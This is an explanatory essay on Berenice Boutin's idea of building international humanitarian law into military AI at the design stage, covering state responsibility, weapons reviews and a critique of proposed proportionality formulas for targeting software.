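# Berenice Boutin on building the law of war into military AI by design

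## Boutin's question and the law behind it

Berenice Boutin is an international lawyer at the Asser Institute, a research centre in The Hague, and at the University of Amsterdam. Throughout her work on military uses of artificial intelligence, she asks whether states can build the law of war into a system while engineers are still designing it, instead of checking the finished product or waiting for it to cause harm. The law of war, which lawyers call international humanitarian law (IHL), limits how the parties to an armed conflict may fight. Boutin calls building this law into a system compliance by design, meaning that a state treats its binding legal obligations as part of the system from the outset and throughout its development.

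She explained the idea for a general audience in the Asser Institute's *Killer Algorithms* (2021), an interview with the University of Amsterdam. She did not want to wait for the technology to exist before checking it against law and ethics, and she did not want lawyers to wait for harm before thinking about the legal consequences. Technology is the result of choices, she argued, so law and ethics should go in right from the start. (The institute published the interview on 14 June 2021.)

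Boutin came to the subject from the law of responsibility. The Asser Institute's profile, *Dr Berenice Boutin*, lists a 2015 doctoral thesis on how to allocate international responsibility when several states run a military operation together, and articles on the Dutch court cases over Dutchbat, the Dutch peacekeeping battalion at Srebrenica. In both settings, many parties contribute to an outcome and it is hard to tell who controlled it, and AI adds more parties. Boutin (2018) wrote in *Technologies for International Law & International Law for Technologies* that the operator may have little control over or understanding of the technology, while the designer is far removed from any damage it later does.

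Boutin pursued the question mainly through a project called Designing International Law and Ethics into Military Artificial Intelligence (DILEMA). It ran from 1 September 2020 to 31 December 2024, according to the Asser Institute's *Designing International Law and Ethics into Military AI (DILEMA)*, and the Dutch Research Council (NWO) funded it with a grant of €615,000. The Asser Institute's *Asser researcher wins NWO grant to research AI in the military context* gives the original title as "Agency and Compliance by Design in Military AI Technologies". The team listed in the Asser Institute's *DILEMA 2023 Conference Materials* (2023) included specialists in international and military law, a philosopher of technology, a computer scientist and a professor of legal knowledge management. The defence manufacturer Thales Nederland, the Dutch Ministry of Defence and the peace organisation PAX took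 part as partners.

DILEMA's overall aim was for military AI to support soldiers' critical judgement and never replace it. Its researchers asked why human agency over military technology matters, in which army functions people must keep it, especially for the sake of legal compliance and accountability, and how engineers can secure it technically. To answer the last question, computer scientists in the project tried writing targeting rules as code.

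### The rules in one attack

Imagine an army fighting near a town. Drone footage shows men carrying long crates into a school. The officer in charge suspects the crates hold rockets and considers an air strike.

She must first apply the rule of distinction, which allows her to direct an attack only at a military objective, never at civilians or civilian objects. A school is normally a civilian object. It becomes a military objective only if the enemy's use of it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. If she doubts whether the school is being used this way, she must presume that it is not. So the crates must hold rockets rather than school desks, and the rockets must still be there. If the enemy moved them out last night and has no other military use for the building, the school is a civilian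 object again and she may not attack it.

Suppose she confirms that the rockets are there, but twenty people live in the house next door. Proportionality forbids the strike if the expected harm to civilians and their property would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage she anticipates. Forty rockets ready to hit an airfield tonight count for more than six rockets without a launcher, but the law gives no figure for how much more, or for how many neighbours' lives would be too many. Both the harm and the advantage are forecasts, so the test concerns what she could expect when she decided, and the number of people killed does not settle whether she met it.

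Precautions are the steps she must take before and during the attack. She must do everything feasible to verify the target. She must choose means and methods that spare civilians as far as feasible, such as using a smaller bomb or attacking when the neighbours are out. She must warn the residents unless circumstances do not permit it. If a lorry will carry the same rockets across empty farmland in the morning, and hitting it there would bring a similar advantage, she must choose the lorry. These duties continue after she gives the order. If a bus full of people pulls up outside while the aircraft is on its way, and the expected harm is now excessive, she must cancel or suspend the attack.

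In its *Frequently asked questions IHL and the escalating conflict in the Middle East* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) describes these as customary rules that states, armed groups and civilians taking a direct part in the fighting must follow in all armed conflicts. Customary rules apply whether or not a state has signed a particular treaty.

The drone footage shows very little of what the officer needs to know. She needs to know what the enemy is using the building for, whether that is still true this morning, what the rockets are for, and who is at home next door. Software that correctly labels the building "school" completes only a small part of this assessment.

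The rules also differ in what it takes to break them. The ban on targeting civilians is a negative obligation, so the officer complies by not doing something. A positive obligation is a duty to take active steps to secure people's rights or to make sure that the law is followed. For example, a state has to teach its soldiers IHL. In her main article on the subject, *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, Boutin observes that negative obligations mostly matter once a system is in use. A programmer building the system is not attacking anyone, but a state can break a positive obligation by failing to act years before the system is used. Her legal case for acting at the design stage therefore relies on positive obligations.

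### Two ways of making software

Whether engineers can put a legal rule into a machine depends on how they build the machine. Boutin divides AI into two broad methods and explains them using the example of recognizing apples.

In rule-based software, programmers write every instruction themselves, in the form "if this, then that". For the software to recognise an apple, they would have to specify the apple's shape and colour, how it differs from a pear or a peach, and so on. The software is fully explainable and predictable, because anyone can trace an answer back to the line that produced it, but nobody can define and code every possibility.

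With machine learning, a computer can learn to recognize apples without developers writing a definition of one. Developers give it a large set of images of apples and other fruit, and a statistical procedure called training finds recurring patterns that distinguish apples from the other fruit. This method led to the advances in face recognition, language processing and prediction. However, usually neither the developers nor the users can explain why the system gave a particular answer, which Boutin calls the "black box" dilemma.

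The patterns an algorithm finds may also differ from the ones a person would pick. Boutin points out that an image recogniser has only pixels to go on. She cites an experiment in which an algorithm trained to tell wolves from huskies treated snow in the background as a defining feature. By contrast, she gives the example of a toddler who has seen a few simplified drawings of a giraffe and then recognises a real one at the zoo. Changes to an image that a person would hardly notice can also cause such an algorithm to make a mistake, which is a serious problem in war because the other side has every reason to make those changes.

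Both methods pose a problem for lawyers. In rule-based software, a programmer can write "if there is doubt about the school, treat it as civilian", and a military lawyer can read the line and object to it. But somebody must then say in advance what counts as doubt, for every building and every kind of evidence. This is the apple problem again, with much worse consequences. A trained model can cope with situations that nobody listed, but it contains no such line for a lawyer to read. Developers have to build the law in less directly, through the training data they choose, the goals they set, the tests they run and the limits they place around the finished model. If the pictures of "military buildings" in the training data mostly show buildings with lorries parked outside, the model may learn to detect lorries, even though no one decided to replace the rule of distinction with a rule about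 lorries.

Boutin published her account in 2022 and drew her examples mainly from image recognition. Elisabeth Hoffberger-Pippan, of the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt, discussed the military use of language models at DILEMA's conference in October 2023. She noted, in the materials published by the Asser Institute, that GPT-4 had passed the bar exam. A model of that kind can state the proportionality rule and discuss the school at length, so machine learning can now handle more than images. This helps someone who has to guarantee compliance less than it seems to, because the model's makers still cannot locate the rule inside it, and a system that can explain a rule may not follow it every time.

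### What counts as military AI

Most public debate about AI and war concerns autonomous weapons, or "killer robots", which select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone has activated them. Boutin thinks this is too narrow. She told her interviewer that DILEMA looked at "military AI in its broadest sense", and in 2021 she was more worried about what she called killer algorithms. She described software that scans images of hundreds of kilometres of terrain, combines them with other data such as phone metadata, and flags a certain spot as a terrorist camp. Such decision-support systems make recommendations and a person formally decides, but people tend to follow a machine's recommendations when they have no real means of checking them.

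Her article lists many other cases. Project Maven, a programme of the US Department of Defense, uses machine learning to process drone footage. In the US Army's Project Convergence, drones send live reconnaissance to algorithms that update digital maps, identify and rank possible targets, match each threat to a weapon and send the targeting information to fire control. Engineers have also worked on underwater systems that find and neutralise naval mines. Boutin also includes medical triage, face recognition to identify the dead, deepfakes for information warfare, and algorithms that inform decisions about whom to detain.

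Some of these uses have nothing to do with killing, but Boutin argues that the line between "lethal" and "non-lethal" uses does not hold, because data that an army collects for surveillance can later be used in targeting. This is a good argument for a wide definition. A law that applied only to the weapon would not cover the earlier step at which software classified the crates as rockets. The wide definition does make her task harder, since a mine-hunting submarine and a detention algorithm raise different legal questions and no single set of design rules will suit both.

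Armies can also adopt civilian technology, such as an image-recognition system that a company developed for some ordinary purpose. In the Asser Institute interview, Boutin noted that the makers of such a system would never have considered the difference between civilians and combatants. She proposed checking the technology when it is transferred to military use and applying existing laws more strictly, and said new laws might also be needed.

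### From values to binding law

Boutin (2021) traces compliance by design to value-sensitive design, an approach from the ethics of technology in which designers identify the ethical values at stake in a product and work them into it during design and development. She makes this connection in *Legal Questions Related to the Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a briefing paper for a committee that advises the Dutch government on international law. She cites the philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven, with whom she had written a position paper on AI and international law in 2018.

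Boutin keeps the method but replaces ethical values with a state's international obligations. She wants developers to treat compliance with those obligations as a system requirement like any other.

The change matters because values, unlike law, are optional. By 2018, companies such as Google and Microsoft had published their own AI principles. In an essay that year, Boutin called this kind of private regulation a useful step, but it was voluntary, varied between firms, and was driven by various interests. A firm that ranks privacy low among its values may lose customers, but a state is legally bound to respect distinction even if the sensors are expensive. *Beyond AI ethics* (Boutin, 2020) therefore urged a move to binding and enforceable rules. Boutin did not think this required much new legislation, since the main task was to interpret and apply existing law, and she expected law to work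 alongside ethics and engineering.

Boutin's position became firmer over these years. In 2018 she presented responsibility for careless design as one possible model, under which states and companies "would be" responsible if they failed to integrate ethical values and international norms with due diligence. In the 2021 briefing paper, she described duties that states already have.

Borrowing from value-sensitive design leaves one difficulty unsolved. Engineers are used to requirements they can test, such as "weighs less than twelve kilograms" or "responds within two seconds". "Causes no excessive harm to civilians" is a legal requirement, but the officer outside the town still has to work out what it means for this school and these neighbours. Before a developer can test for it, someone has to decide what the system will count as harm and as military advantage, and whether the system or the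 officer will compare them.

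## The duty to design for compliance, from specification to use

Answering such questions takes time and money, so a ministry in a hurry may leave them to the officer. Boutin argues that a state that does this can break international law even before anyone uses the system.

Boutin's argument starts from the law of state responsibility, the general rules on when a state must answer for breaking international law. A state commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its obligations, even if nobody suffers damage. She notes that a state that causes damage without breaching an obligation is not responsible under these rules.

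Conduct at the design stage is easy to attribute to the state, because the state is acting when a defence ministry's engineers write software or its purchasing office signs a contract. Boutin therefore only needs to show that some obligation already applies at that stage.

Boutin bases this duty mainly on Common Article 1 of the four Geneva Conventions of 1949, which obliges states to respect the Conventions and ensure respect for them. In its commentary, the ICRC interprets the article as including a duty to prevent violations, for example by training soldiers. Boutin applies the same duty to software. A state must make sure that its AI can comply with IHL, design and train algorithms to IHL standards, and refrain from developing or adopting technology that cannot comply.

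Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, also requires states to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon, means or method of warfare in some or all circumstances. This duty applies when a state studies, develops, buys or adopts one. Human rights law applies at this stage too, and Boutin uses it to cover technology with civilian origins.

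None of these rules mentions AI, but Boutin does not think they need to. The International Court of Justice held in 1996 that humanitarian law applies to all weapons, including future ones. States have since come close to her position. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly affirmed, by 159 votes to two with five abstentions, that international law applies throughout the life cycle of military AI (Sari and Evans, 2026, *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict*). But the resolution covers only "matters governed by" international law, so states can still disagree about which design decisions the law governs.

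Boutin concludes that failing to build the law into a system can itself be a breach. Her conclusion depends on a reasonable analogy between training soldiers and training software. If a state must teach IHL to the officer who chooses targets, it is hard to see why it would have no duty when it builds the software that proposes targets to her.

### What the state must do at each stage

Boutin says the duty applies to development, training, testing and purchase, but she does not work through an example. Suppose an army wants software that flags buildings where the enemy stores rockets.

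The army first has to write a specification. It might require the software to show how old its footage is, to treat a building as civilian when its status is in doubt, and to warn the officer when it has no information about the house next door. Jonathan Kwik, a researcher at the Asser Institute, identified this step as a weak spot in a 2026 presentation to military lawyers in Brussels, *Risks to IHL Compliance*. He says developers receive abstract principles and many lack legal expertise, so they may invest in features that do not comply with the law.

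Even a lawyer could not give the developers a single figure for how much certainty about a target the law requires. Sari and Evans point out that there is no agreement on whether a "high" level of certainty means a probability of 0.72, 0.81 or 0.98. The law also requires more certainty from a headquarters planning a strike at a time of its choosing than from a patrol returning fire in an ambush, so a single threshold in the specification would be wrong for one of them.

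Developers have to choose training data that resemble the place where the army will fight. If local schools receive food in long crates, the data need to include many pictures of ordinary deliveries. Testers then have to measure the errors that matter legally. An officer learns little from an overall accuracy of 95% if most of the errors involve schools full of children. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, warn that developers may optimise such systems for technical performance instead of legal compliance, and that no simulation fully reproduces a battlefield.

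Boutin holds an army that buys software from a company to the same standard. The army must check that the company designed the product in line with the state's obligations, ask for the information it needs, and run its own tests. Technical complexity, secrecy and wilful blindness do not excuse a failure to do so. A ministry would find it hard to show that it had met this duty if it accepted "our training data are confidential" as a final answer.

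Boutin also calls for risk assessment, auditing, certification and continued monitoring. She acknowledged in 2022 that researchers still had to develop the technical protocols for testing and certifying legal compliance, so states did not yet have all the tools to carry out this duty.

Monitoring has to cover the users as well as the software. Assaad and Dorsey give the example of Project Maven, whose operators experimented with the video-analysis tool and later used it for targeting. A legal review of the original use would not have covered the new one.

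### When a system cannot comply

Boutin argues that when a system cannot technically be made to comply with a legal principle, the state must either halt development or redesign the system with enough human involvement to achieve compliance. If the state continues after the system has been shown to be unable to comply, it fails in its duty of diligence and becomes responsible. That responsibility brings a duty to cease the wrongful conduct, so the state would have to stop or change the project.

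Boutin concedes that distinction and proportionality "may not be reducible to code", but she argues that compliance remains the benchmark. In her view, when a rule cannot be encoded, the state should limit what the technology is used for. If no one can program the proportionality test, for example, the army may not let the software decide whether an attack is proportionate. The software could estimate how many people are in the house next to the target, and an officer could then judge whether the expected harm would be excessive.

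This answers the objection, because the state owes compliance and code is only one means of achieving it. But compliance then depends heavily on human involvement, and an officer who clicks "approve" on recommendations she cannot check would not satisfy the rule. She would need time and information, and providing them may remove the army's reason for wanting the system. Sari and Evans observe that if a commander cannot tell how an opaque system reached its recommendation, her staff may have to gather and reassess the intelligence by hand, which would slow targeting to human speed again.

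It is also unclear when the rule applies. Tests measure error rates under particular conditions and rarely prove that a system "cannot" comply. The same software might be lawful to use against tanks in an empty desert and unlawful in a town, and its developers can always promise that the next version will perform better. Boutin does not say who must show that a system cannot comply, or how strong the evidence must be. In practice, her rule would probably restrict where and how an army uses a system more often than it would end a project.

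Sari and Evans, who write about British law and policy, argue that Article 36 requires a state to determine whether using a weapon would be lawful, but does not prohibit the state from developing or possessing one it could never lawfully use. The United Kingdom may therefore design and keep such a system unless another rule, such as an arms control treaty, forbids it.

If they are right, Boutin cannot derive the stopping rule from Article 36 and has to rely on Common Article 1. That article is enough when a ministry intends to deploy the system, since a state can hardly claim to be preventing violations while it prepares a tool that will cause them. The argument is much less convincing for a laboratory prototype that nobody plans to deploy, especially if the engineers built it to find out whether compliance is possible.

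### How much care the law demands

A duty of diligence requires a state to make a proper effort, so the state can meet it even if something later goes wrong. Boutin does not say how much effort is enough. In the body of her article, she writes that AI must be designed "in full compliance" with international norms, but in the conclusion she describes an obligation "to seek to integrate" them. A state that tests carefully but still produces a flawed product would fail the stricter standard and might meet the weaker one. The weaker standard fits a duty of diligence better but protects civilians less.

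This is why she considers strict liability, under which a state would have to answer for harm even if it had taken care. Some regimes for environmental damage already treat hazardous but lawful activities this way. Boutin thinks states should debate the idea for military AI, for instance at their annual meetings under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and says it would require new rules. Existing state responsibility depends on a breach, and a state that has done everything diligence requires has not breached that duty, so reinterpreting Common Article 1 could not make a state responsible on the basis of harm alone.

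The scope of Article 36 is also uncertain. Boutin argues that it covers some AI that is not a weapon, because such a system can be a "means or method of warfare". Sari and Evans disagree with Boutin about many decision-support systems. They analyse a fictional case in which a commander orders an urgent strike on the advice of software that relied on flawed data about civilian movements. They conclude that the software is neither a means nor a method of attack, because it only informs her decision. They think it could count as a method if other units struck the targets it chose without anyone making a further decision.

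Their distinction awkwardly places software outside mandatory review if a person formally approves each target, even if she has no real ability to check it. The law still governs the software's use, because she must obey IHL herself and Common Article 1 is not limited to weapons. But the state no longer has to examine the system at a fixed point before use.

An Article 36 review might not catch the problem anyway. Assaad and Dorsey think that Lavender and Gospel, systems the Israeli military used to generate targets in Gaza, could in principle have passed a formal review. They think the problems lay mainly in how the military used the systems, and in the volume and speed of the targets they produced. This is another reason to treat Common Article 1 as the stronger basis for Boutin's argument, since a duty to prevent violations continues after a system passes review.

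### Products that companies develop first

The duty Boutin describes binds states, but companies now build much of the technology. Article 36 does not apply when a firm develops a system independently of government. Under UN and OECD guidelines, businesses should respect IHL, but the guidelines are not binding. An employee who helps someone commit a grave breach of the Geneva Conventions can be liable under British criminal law, but that liability concerns the system's use, long after its design.

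Sari and Evans show that the timing of legal advice depends on how a system is procured. In traditional procurement, a ministry describes what it needs and firms bid to supply it, so the ministry's lawyers can influence the design. Companies such as Anduril and Helsing instead use private investment to develop products before a government orders them. If a legal review then finds a problem, the ministry must pay for a redesign, restrict the system's use or give it up. It becomes more tempting to interpret the law loosely enough to approve the system when the army needs it urgently.

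The ministry also gives these firms little legal guidance. Its directive on AI, JSP 936, has almost 50 paragraphs on ethics and three on law, and it tells developers to get their own legal advice. Sari and Evans object that a start-up cannot decide what Britain's treaty obligations mean. They want the ministry to settle its interpretation of those obligations, turn it into performance requirements and talk to companies early.

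Boutin responds to the industry problem by arguing that the state must investigate what it buys and must regulate companies within its jurisdiction to protect human rights. Those duties could put real pressure on a firm that wants a defence contract, but they do not oblige the firm to deliver a lawful product. Sari and Evans also want military AI to be compatible with the law by design, but mainly because Britain would otherwise waste money on systems it cannot use. A government could therefore adopt most of Boutin's programme without accepting that international law already requires it.

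### Failures that nobody could foresee

Diligence at the design stage cannot prevent every failure. Kwik (2025), in *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, gives two hypothetical examples. In one, autonomous drones kill several civilians during a month of operations because the pattern on their traditional clothing, seen from a particular angle, causes the software to misidentify them. The testers had checked regional dress, but not from that angle. In the other, officers under pressure send hurried requests to a language model that advises on targets. Their urgent wording leads the model to favour speed over accuracy, and many of the targets they approve turn out to be civilian.

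Kwik assumes that everyone involved had tested and reviewed these systems properly, so the first deaths do not show a lack of diligence. He is concerned with what happens after them. Many rules on repeating a legal review apply when someone modifies a system, but nobody had modified these. People had discovered flaws that were there from the start.

He therefore proposes that legal approval should always be provisional. Reviewers would keep collecting data after deployment and could restrict a system or withdraw its approval at once. Because that process may still take too long, commanders would also have to share reports and act on them. A platoon that sees one mistaken strike may dismiss it as an accident, but reports from several platoons would show that the drones keep misidentifying local civilians.

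A commander who learned this could ground the drones, or use them only after extra surveillance had found no local civilians in the area. Kwik thinks it would be unreasonable to check only for distinctive clothing, because nobody has yet confirmed that clothing is the cause. He would suspend the targeting adviser system immediately.

The chapter version (2026), in a book Boutin edited with two colleagues, extends her approach into the period of use. Kwik presents the full framework as best practice, since the wording of Article 36 does not clearly require reviews after a state has adopted a system. Once a commander has the reports, however, the risk is foreseeable and the existing duty of precautions obliges her to respond. This gives a careless army a reason not to collect reports. Boutin refuses to accept wilful blindness in buying systems, and extending that point to monitoring them would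 be a good answer.

The Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (GC REAIM), which the Dutch foreign ministry launched in 2023, has recommended similar measures. Its members include Jeroen van den Hoven, whose work on value-sensitive design influenced Boutin. Its *Responsible by Design* (2025) calls for developers to integrate legal and ethical compliance from the earliest stage and throughout a system's life. *Responsible by Design* treats law and ethics together, while Boutin separates binding obligations from values. It also makes recommendations to states, armed forces and companies without arguing that a state that ignores them is already in breach.

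The commission wants "termination obligations" from the design stage onwards but does not say what would trigger them. Boutin's stopping rule is an attempt to specify a trigger. The commission is more specific about procurement and records. It warns that Article 36 reviews may be insufficient now that industry has a larger role, and urges states to make companies show early in the contracting process that they have reduced the risks. It also recommends legal audits after deployment because laws and norms change, whereas Kwik wants new reviews because people learn new facts about the machine.

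GC REAIM also asks developers and armed forces to record training data, model settings, software changes and the points at which people intervened. These records would help answer the question Boutin leaves open, because an investigator could use them to compare what a state knew about a system with what it did next.

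## Writing the targeting rules as code

Before a state can build proportionality into software, someone must decide what the software should calculate. Tomasz Zurek, a computer scientist on the DILEMA project, worked on this problem with Jonathan Kwik and Tom van Engers, a professor of legal knowledge management who was also on the team. The model they produced is not Boutin's work. The DILEMA Project's *2022 Research Highlights and Overview* (2023) lists their papers separately from her article on state responsibility and does not name her as an author of any of them.

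Kwik, Zurek and van Engers first presented the model at a workshop in May 2022, in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*. Zurek, Kwik and van Engers (2023) gave a fuller version in *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law*. They disagree with critics who say that nobody can put distinction, proportionality and precautions into a machine. They argue that a programmer could in principle do it, though they do not claim that anyone can yet build all the parts.

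The blueprint covers everything a commander does when she chooses and attacks a target, but an army could use a single part of it, such as the part that advises on proportionality. The commander remains legally responsible for whatever she delegates. She has to know how reliable the system is and roughly how it will behave in the field.

### Learned perception and written rules

The authors started from the targeting cycle that NATO commanders follow. A commander studies the goals of the operation, identifies targets, compares weapons, assigns one to each target, carries out the attack and assesses the result. The authors worked out which legal tests apply at each stage and rebuilt the process as software. The software compares "decisions", each of which combines a target, weapon, munition and method of delivery, so two different bombs for the same building count as two decisions.

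The model has two parts. The cognitive part lists the available decisions, removes those aimed at unlawful targets, predicts the results of each remaining decision, and scores those results for military advantage and effect on civilians. The reasoning part applies the legal tests to those scores. Developers may use machine learning for much of the cognitive part, but they must write the reasoning part as explicit rules.

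Zurek and colleagues divide the work this way because of what the law requires a commander to explain. Suppose the enemy's high command is meeting in a hotel where civilians are staying. One reasonable commander might attack and another might not, and both choices would be lawful. The commander who attacks must be able to state the advantage and the harm she expected, but she isn't expected to say how much weight she gave to each additional civilian. The researchers infer that the scoring can be less transparent than the legal tests. However, the army must justify its decision in the assessment at the end of the cycle, so they want the software to apply every legal test openly.

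Other designers have relied on a single method. Zurek and colleagues describe Google's self-driving cars as learning to follow traffic rules from labelled data, whereas Ronald Arkin and colleagues designed a military robot in 2012 entirely around written rules. Zurek and colleagues doubt that either approach would work for targeting, because a purely learned system would struggle to perform the specific tests that IHL requires, and written rules alone cannot cope with a changing battlefield.

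Distinction fits awkwardly into this scheme. The authors treat it as a filter that runs before the software predicts any results, and they give no formula for what makes a target lawful. They assume that a working filter exists, though they concede that it would need sophisticated recognition of objects and situations. They expect software to tell military aircraft from civilian ones soon, but consider it much harder to recognise whether a person is taking a direct part in the fighting. The officer who suspects rockets in a school would therefore get no explicit rule from the model for deciding whether the school is a lawful target, which is the first question she has to answer.

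Testers would also check the two parts differently. They would measure how accurate the cognitive part's sensors, predictions and scores are in the task the army has planned. For the reasoning part, Kwik and colleagues call for formal and legal verification, which means establishing that the formulas express the law and that the software applies them correctly.

### The five tests

In the formulas, MA(x) is the military advantage expected from decision x and IH(x) is the incidental harm to civilians. Both are numerical scores.

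Article 57(3) of Additional Protocol I required the officer to choose the lorry over the school, because the lorry offered a similar advantage with less danger to civilians. The 2022 paper expresses this rule as "if MA(x) ≈ MA(y) and IH(x) < IH(y), select x". The 2023 version replaces the "approximately equal" sign with an equals sign, so x fails only if another decision brings exactly the same advantage with less harm. Taken literally, the test would almost never apply, because two calculated scores will seldom match exactly. The software would not compare a target worth 8.00 with one worth 8.01, even if far more people lived next to one of them.

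In the 2022 paper, a decision x passes the proportionality test if IH(x)/MA(x) ≤ p, where IH(x) is its incidental harm and MA(x) is its military advantage. The threshold p is the highest acceptable ratio of harm to advantage, and somebody has to choose its value.

Harm minimisation selects the decision with the lowest IH/MA ratio. It uses a ratio instead of choosing the least harmful attack because IHL requires only feasible precautions. A commander may reject a safer method if it would sacrifice too much military advantage.

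The goal test is a military requirement, not a legal one. The commander sets minimum scores for overall advantage or for parts of it, such as ground gained, and the software drops any decision that scores below a minimum. A decision x passes if v(x) ≥ g for every score v that has a minimum g.

The treaty test checks the features of an attack, such as the type of ammunition, against a set of forbidden features. A decision passes if none of its features matches. This works for a weapon that a treaty bans outright, but some treaties forbid a weapon only in certain circumstances, which a list of banned weapons cannot express. The authors say the module should cover such rules too, but leave the details to later work.

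If several decisions pass all five tests, the software ranks them by military advantage. If none passes, the authors conclude that no attack can both meet the commander's goals and comply with IHL. The software can repeat the process when new intelligence arrives, which helps meet the duty to call off an attack if the facts change. None of the five tests covers the duty to warn civilians, although Kwik and colleagues list it among the precautions that apply before an attack.

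### Trying the formulas on four decisions

Neither paper tests the formulas with numbers, but four invented decisions reveal two problems. The last column of the table shows the result of the proportionality formula printed in 2023.

| Decision | MA | IH | IH/MA (2022 formula) | Lowest p that passes the 2023 formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 | 0.25 | 16 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| C | 8 | 3 | 0.375 | 24 |
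| D | 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 5 |

If p is 0.5, A, C and D are proportionate under the 2022 formula and only B is disproportionate. This is the right kind of result, since B brings the least advantage and does the most harm.

The 2023 article replaces harm with a score called Civ, which measures how well civilians fare and is "inversely proportional" to harm. The simplest version is Civ = 1/IH. The text correctly describes proportionality as a rule against excessive harm, but the printed formula is MA ≤ p × Civ. If harm stays the same, a greater military advantage now makes the test harder to pass, which is the opposite of the legal rule.

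For A, Civ is 1/2, so A passes only if p is at least 16. For B, Civ is 1/4, but its advantage is so small that it passes when p is 8, a value at which the formula rejects A. An attack with no military advantage would pass this test at any positive value of p, although another test might still remove it.

Reversing the inequality would not solve the problem. With MA ≥ p × Civ, a greater advantage would help an attack pass, but so would greater harm, because it lowers Civ. The 2022 rule in the new notation would be MA × Civ ≥ 1/p. If p is 0.5, the product must be at least 2, so A (4), C (about 2.7) and D (5) pass and B (0.5) fails. The authors multiply the same two scores in their 2023 minimisation formula, so the error looks like a slip in notation rather than a misunderstanding of the law.

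The other problem arises when the software combines the tests, and correcting the proportionality formula doesn't fix it. Suppose the commander needs a military advantage of at least 6. The minimisation test compares all four decisions and keeps only D, which has the lowest ratio of harm to advantage. The goal test then removes D because its advantage is only 5. No decision is left, so by the paper's reasoning no lawful attack could achieve her goal. Yet A seems the obvious choice, because it is proportionate, meets her goal and does less harm than C for the same advantage.

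The law does not require this result. If A and D are different targets, Article 57(3) requires her to prefer D only if it offers a similar advantage. If they are different ways of attacking one target, Kwik and colleagues themselves say that she may reject a safer option that sacrifices too much advantage. Their method ends by ranking the remaining decisions, which suggests that they did not intend such a strict filter, since at most one decision would remain unless two or more tied for the best ratio.

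The simplest repair is to apply the goal test first and minimise harm among the decisions that remain. The software would then compare A with C and choose A. However, this would give the commander's goal much more influence over the legal result. If she set the minimum advantage unnecessarily high, she could exclude all the less harmful options before the software compared them. Somebody would have to check that the goal was reasonable.

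At the JURIX conference on legal information systems in December 2022, Zurek, Mohajeriparizi and colleagues presented a formal model and an experimental verification of a system that controls a military device's compliance with IHL (*Can a Military Autonomous Device Follow International Humanitarian Law?*). In 2023, Zurek and colleagues wrote that experiments had verified "some of" their tests. They still planned an experiment on whether developers could obtain the scoring functions the tests depend on.

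A later paper, *Values, Proportionality, and Uncertainty in Military Autonomous Devices* (2024), describes proportionality as a test that rules out attacks causing excessive collateral damage. This matches the 2022 formula but not the one printed in 2023. The paper is mainly about how to combine the scoring of an attack with uncertainty about its results.

### Where the scores come from

The software has to score forecasts, so it must account for uncertainty. For each decision, it takes the reasonably likely results, multiplies each one's score by its probability, and adds the products. If a strike has a 90% chance of bringing an advantage of 10 and a 10% chance of bringing none, its expected advantage is 9.

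This calculation can badly understate harm if it averages Civ scores. A strike that is equally likely to cause harm of 1 or 100 has an average harm of 50.5. But if Civ is 1/IH, the two results score 1 and 0.01, which average 0.505, about the same score as a certain harm of 2. The strike would look about as harmful as A, despite its even chance of disaster. Developers could avoid this by averaging the harm before converting it into Civ. They would also have to decide which results are too unlikely to include. If they ignored everything below 2%, they would leave out a 1% chance of a crowded bus arriving.

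The scores are hard to produce even for a single, certain result. The software has to express advantage and harm as numbers, which a human commander does not need to do. The authors treat military advantage as a general value made up of narrower ones, such as gaining ground or disrupting enemy activity. They took their list of narrower values from *Computational Modelling of the Proportionality Analysis under International Humanitarian Law* (2022), in which Zurek, Woodcock and colleagues proposed a way of weighing harm against advantage in decision-support systems.

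Zurek and colleagues suggest two ways to obtain the scoring functions. One is to have developers write a formula that calculates a score from facts such as the weapon's characteristics and the numbers of soldiers, civilians and buildings. They say current systems already use this kind of mechanism. A formula is easy to inspect and works well for simple comparisons, since every commander would agree that five civilian deaths are better than ten. It is much harder to write one that determines whether destroying a museum and its art is worse than destroying a hotel with civilians inside.

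Developers can instead learn the scores from human ratings. People read descriptions of possible results and rate each one numerically for military advantage and for its effect on civilians. A statistical model then learns to predict how they would rate a new result. Developers no longer have to write down how a museum compares with a hotel, but the scores depend on who the raters were and how they understood the scale.

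The choice of scale affects the legal result. Suppose a different group of raters gives every decision four times as many points for military advantage. B now has an advantage of 8 and a harm of 4, so its ratio falls from 2 to 0.5 and it passes the 2022 proportionality test, even though the attack, the formula and the value of p are the same. A lawyer therefore cannot decide whether p = 0.5 is acceptable without knowing how the developers produced the scores.

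The explicit tests also cannot correct a bad score. If the software predicts harm of 2 from A when it should have predicted 5, the true ratio is 5/8, or 0.625, and the attack should fail at p = 0.5. The attack would instead pass with a ratio of 2/8, or 0.25, and the record would show a correct calculation.

An army could have a commander estimate the harm and advantage, and use the software only to compare her numbers. This would be consistent with Boutin's view that states should limit what a system does when they cannot encode a rule. If the software scores attacks automatically, people still influence it indirectly, through the formulas they write or the examples they rate. Zurek and colleagues ask whether that influence amounts to human control, but do not answer the question. They acknowledge that the main difficulty is evaluating each decision's military advantage and incidental harm,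 rather than comparing the scores, and call this evaluation "the key technical and moral challenge".

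## What code leaves to human judgement, and the link to value alignment

A proportionality formula gives one answer for each pair of scores, but the law often allows more than one. The legal test is what a reasonable commander would have concluded, and reasonable commanders can disagree about the same attack.

Suppose ten experienced officers consider the strike on the school, and all of them know about the rockets and the twenty people next door. Six think the expected harm is acceptable and four think it is excessive. A better sensor would not settle the disagreement, because the officers agree on the facts.

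Developers have to decide how the software should handle this disagreement. If they train it on the officers' ratings, it may learn an average view that none of the ten holds. If they choose a threshold that permits the strike, the view of six officers becomes the army's policy. A badly chosen threshold affects more attacks than one officer's poor judgement would, because it applies to every attack the software assesses.

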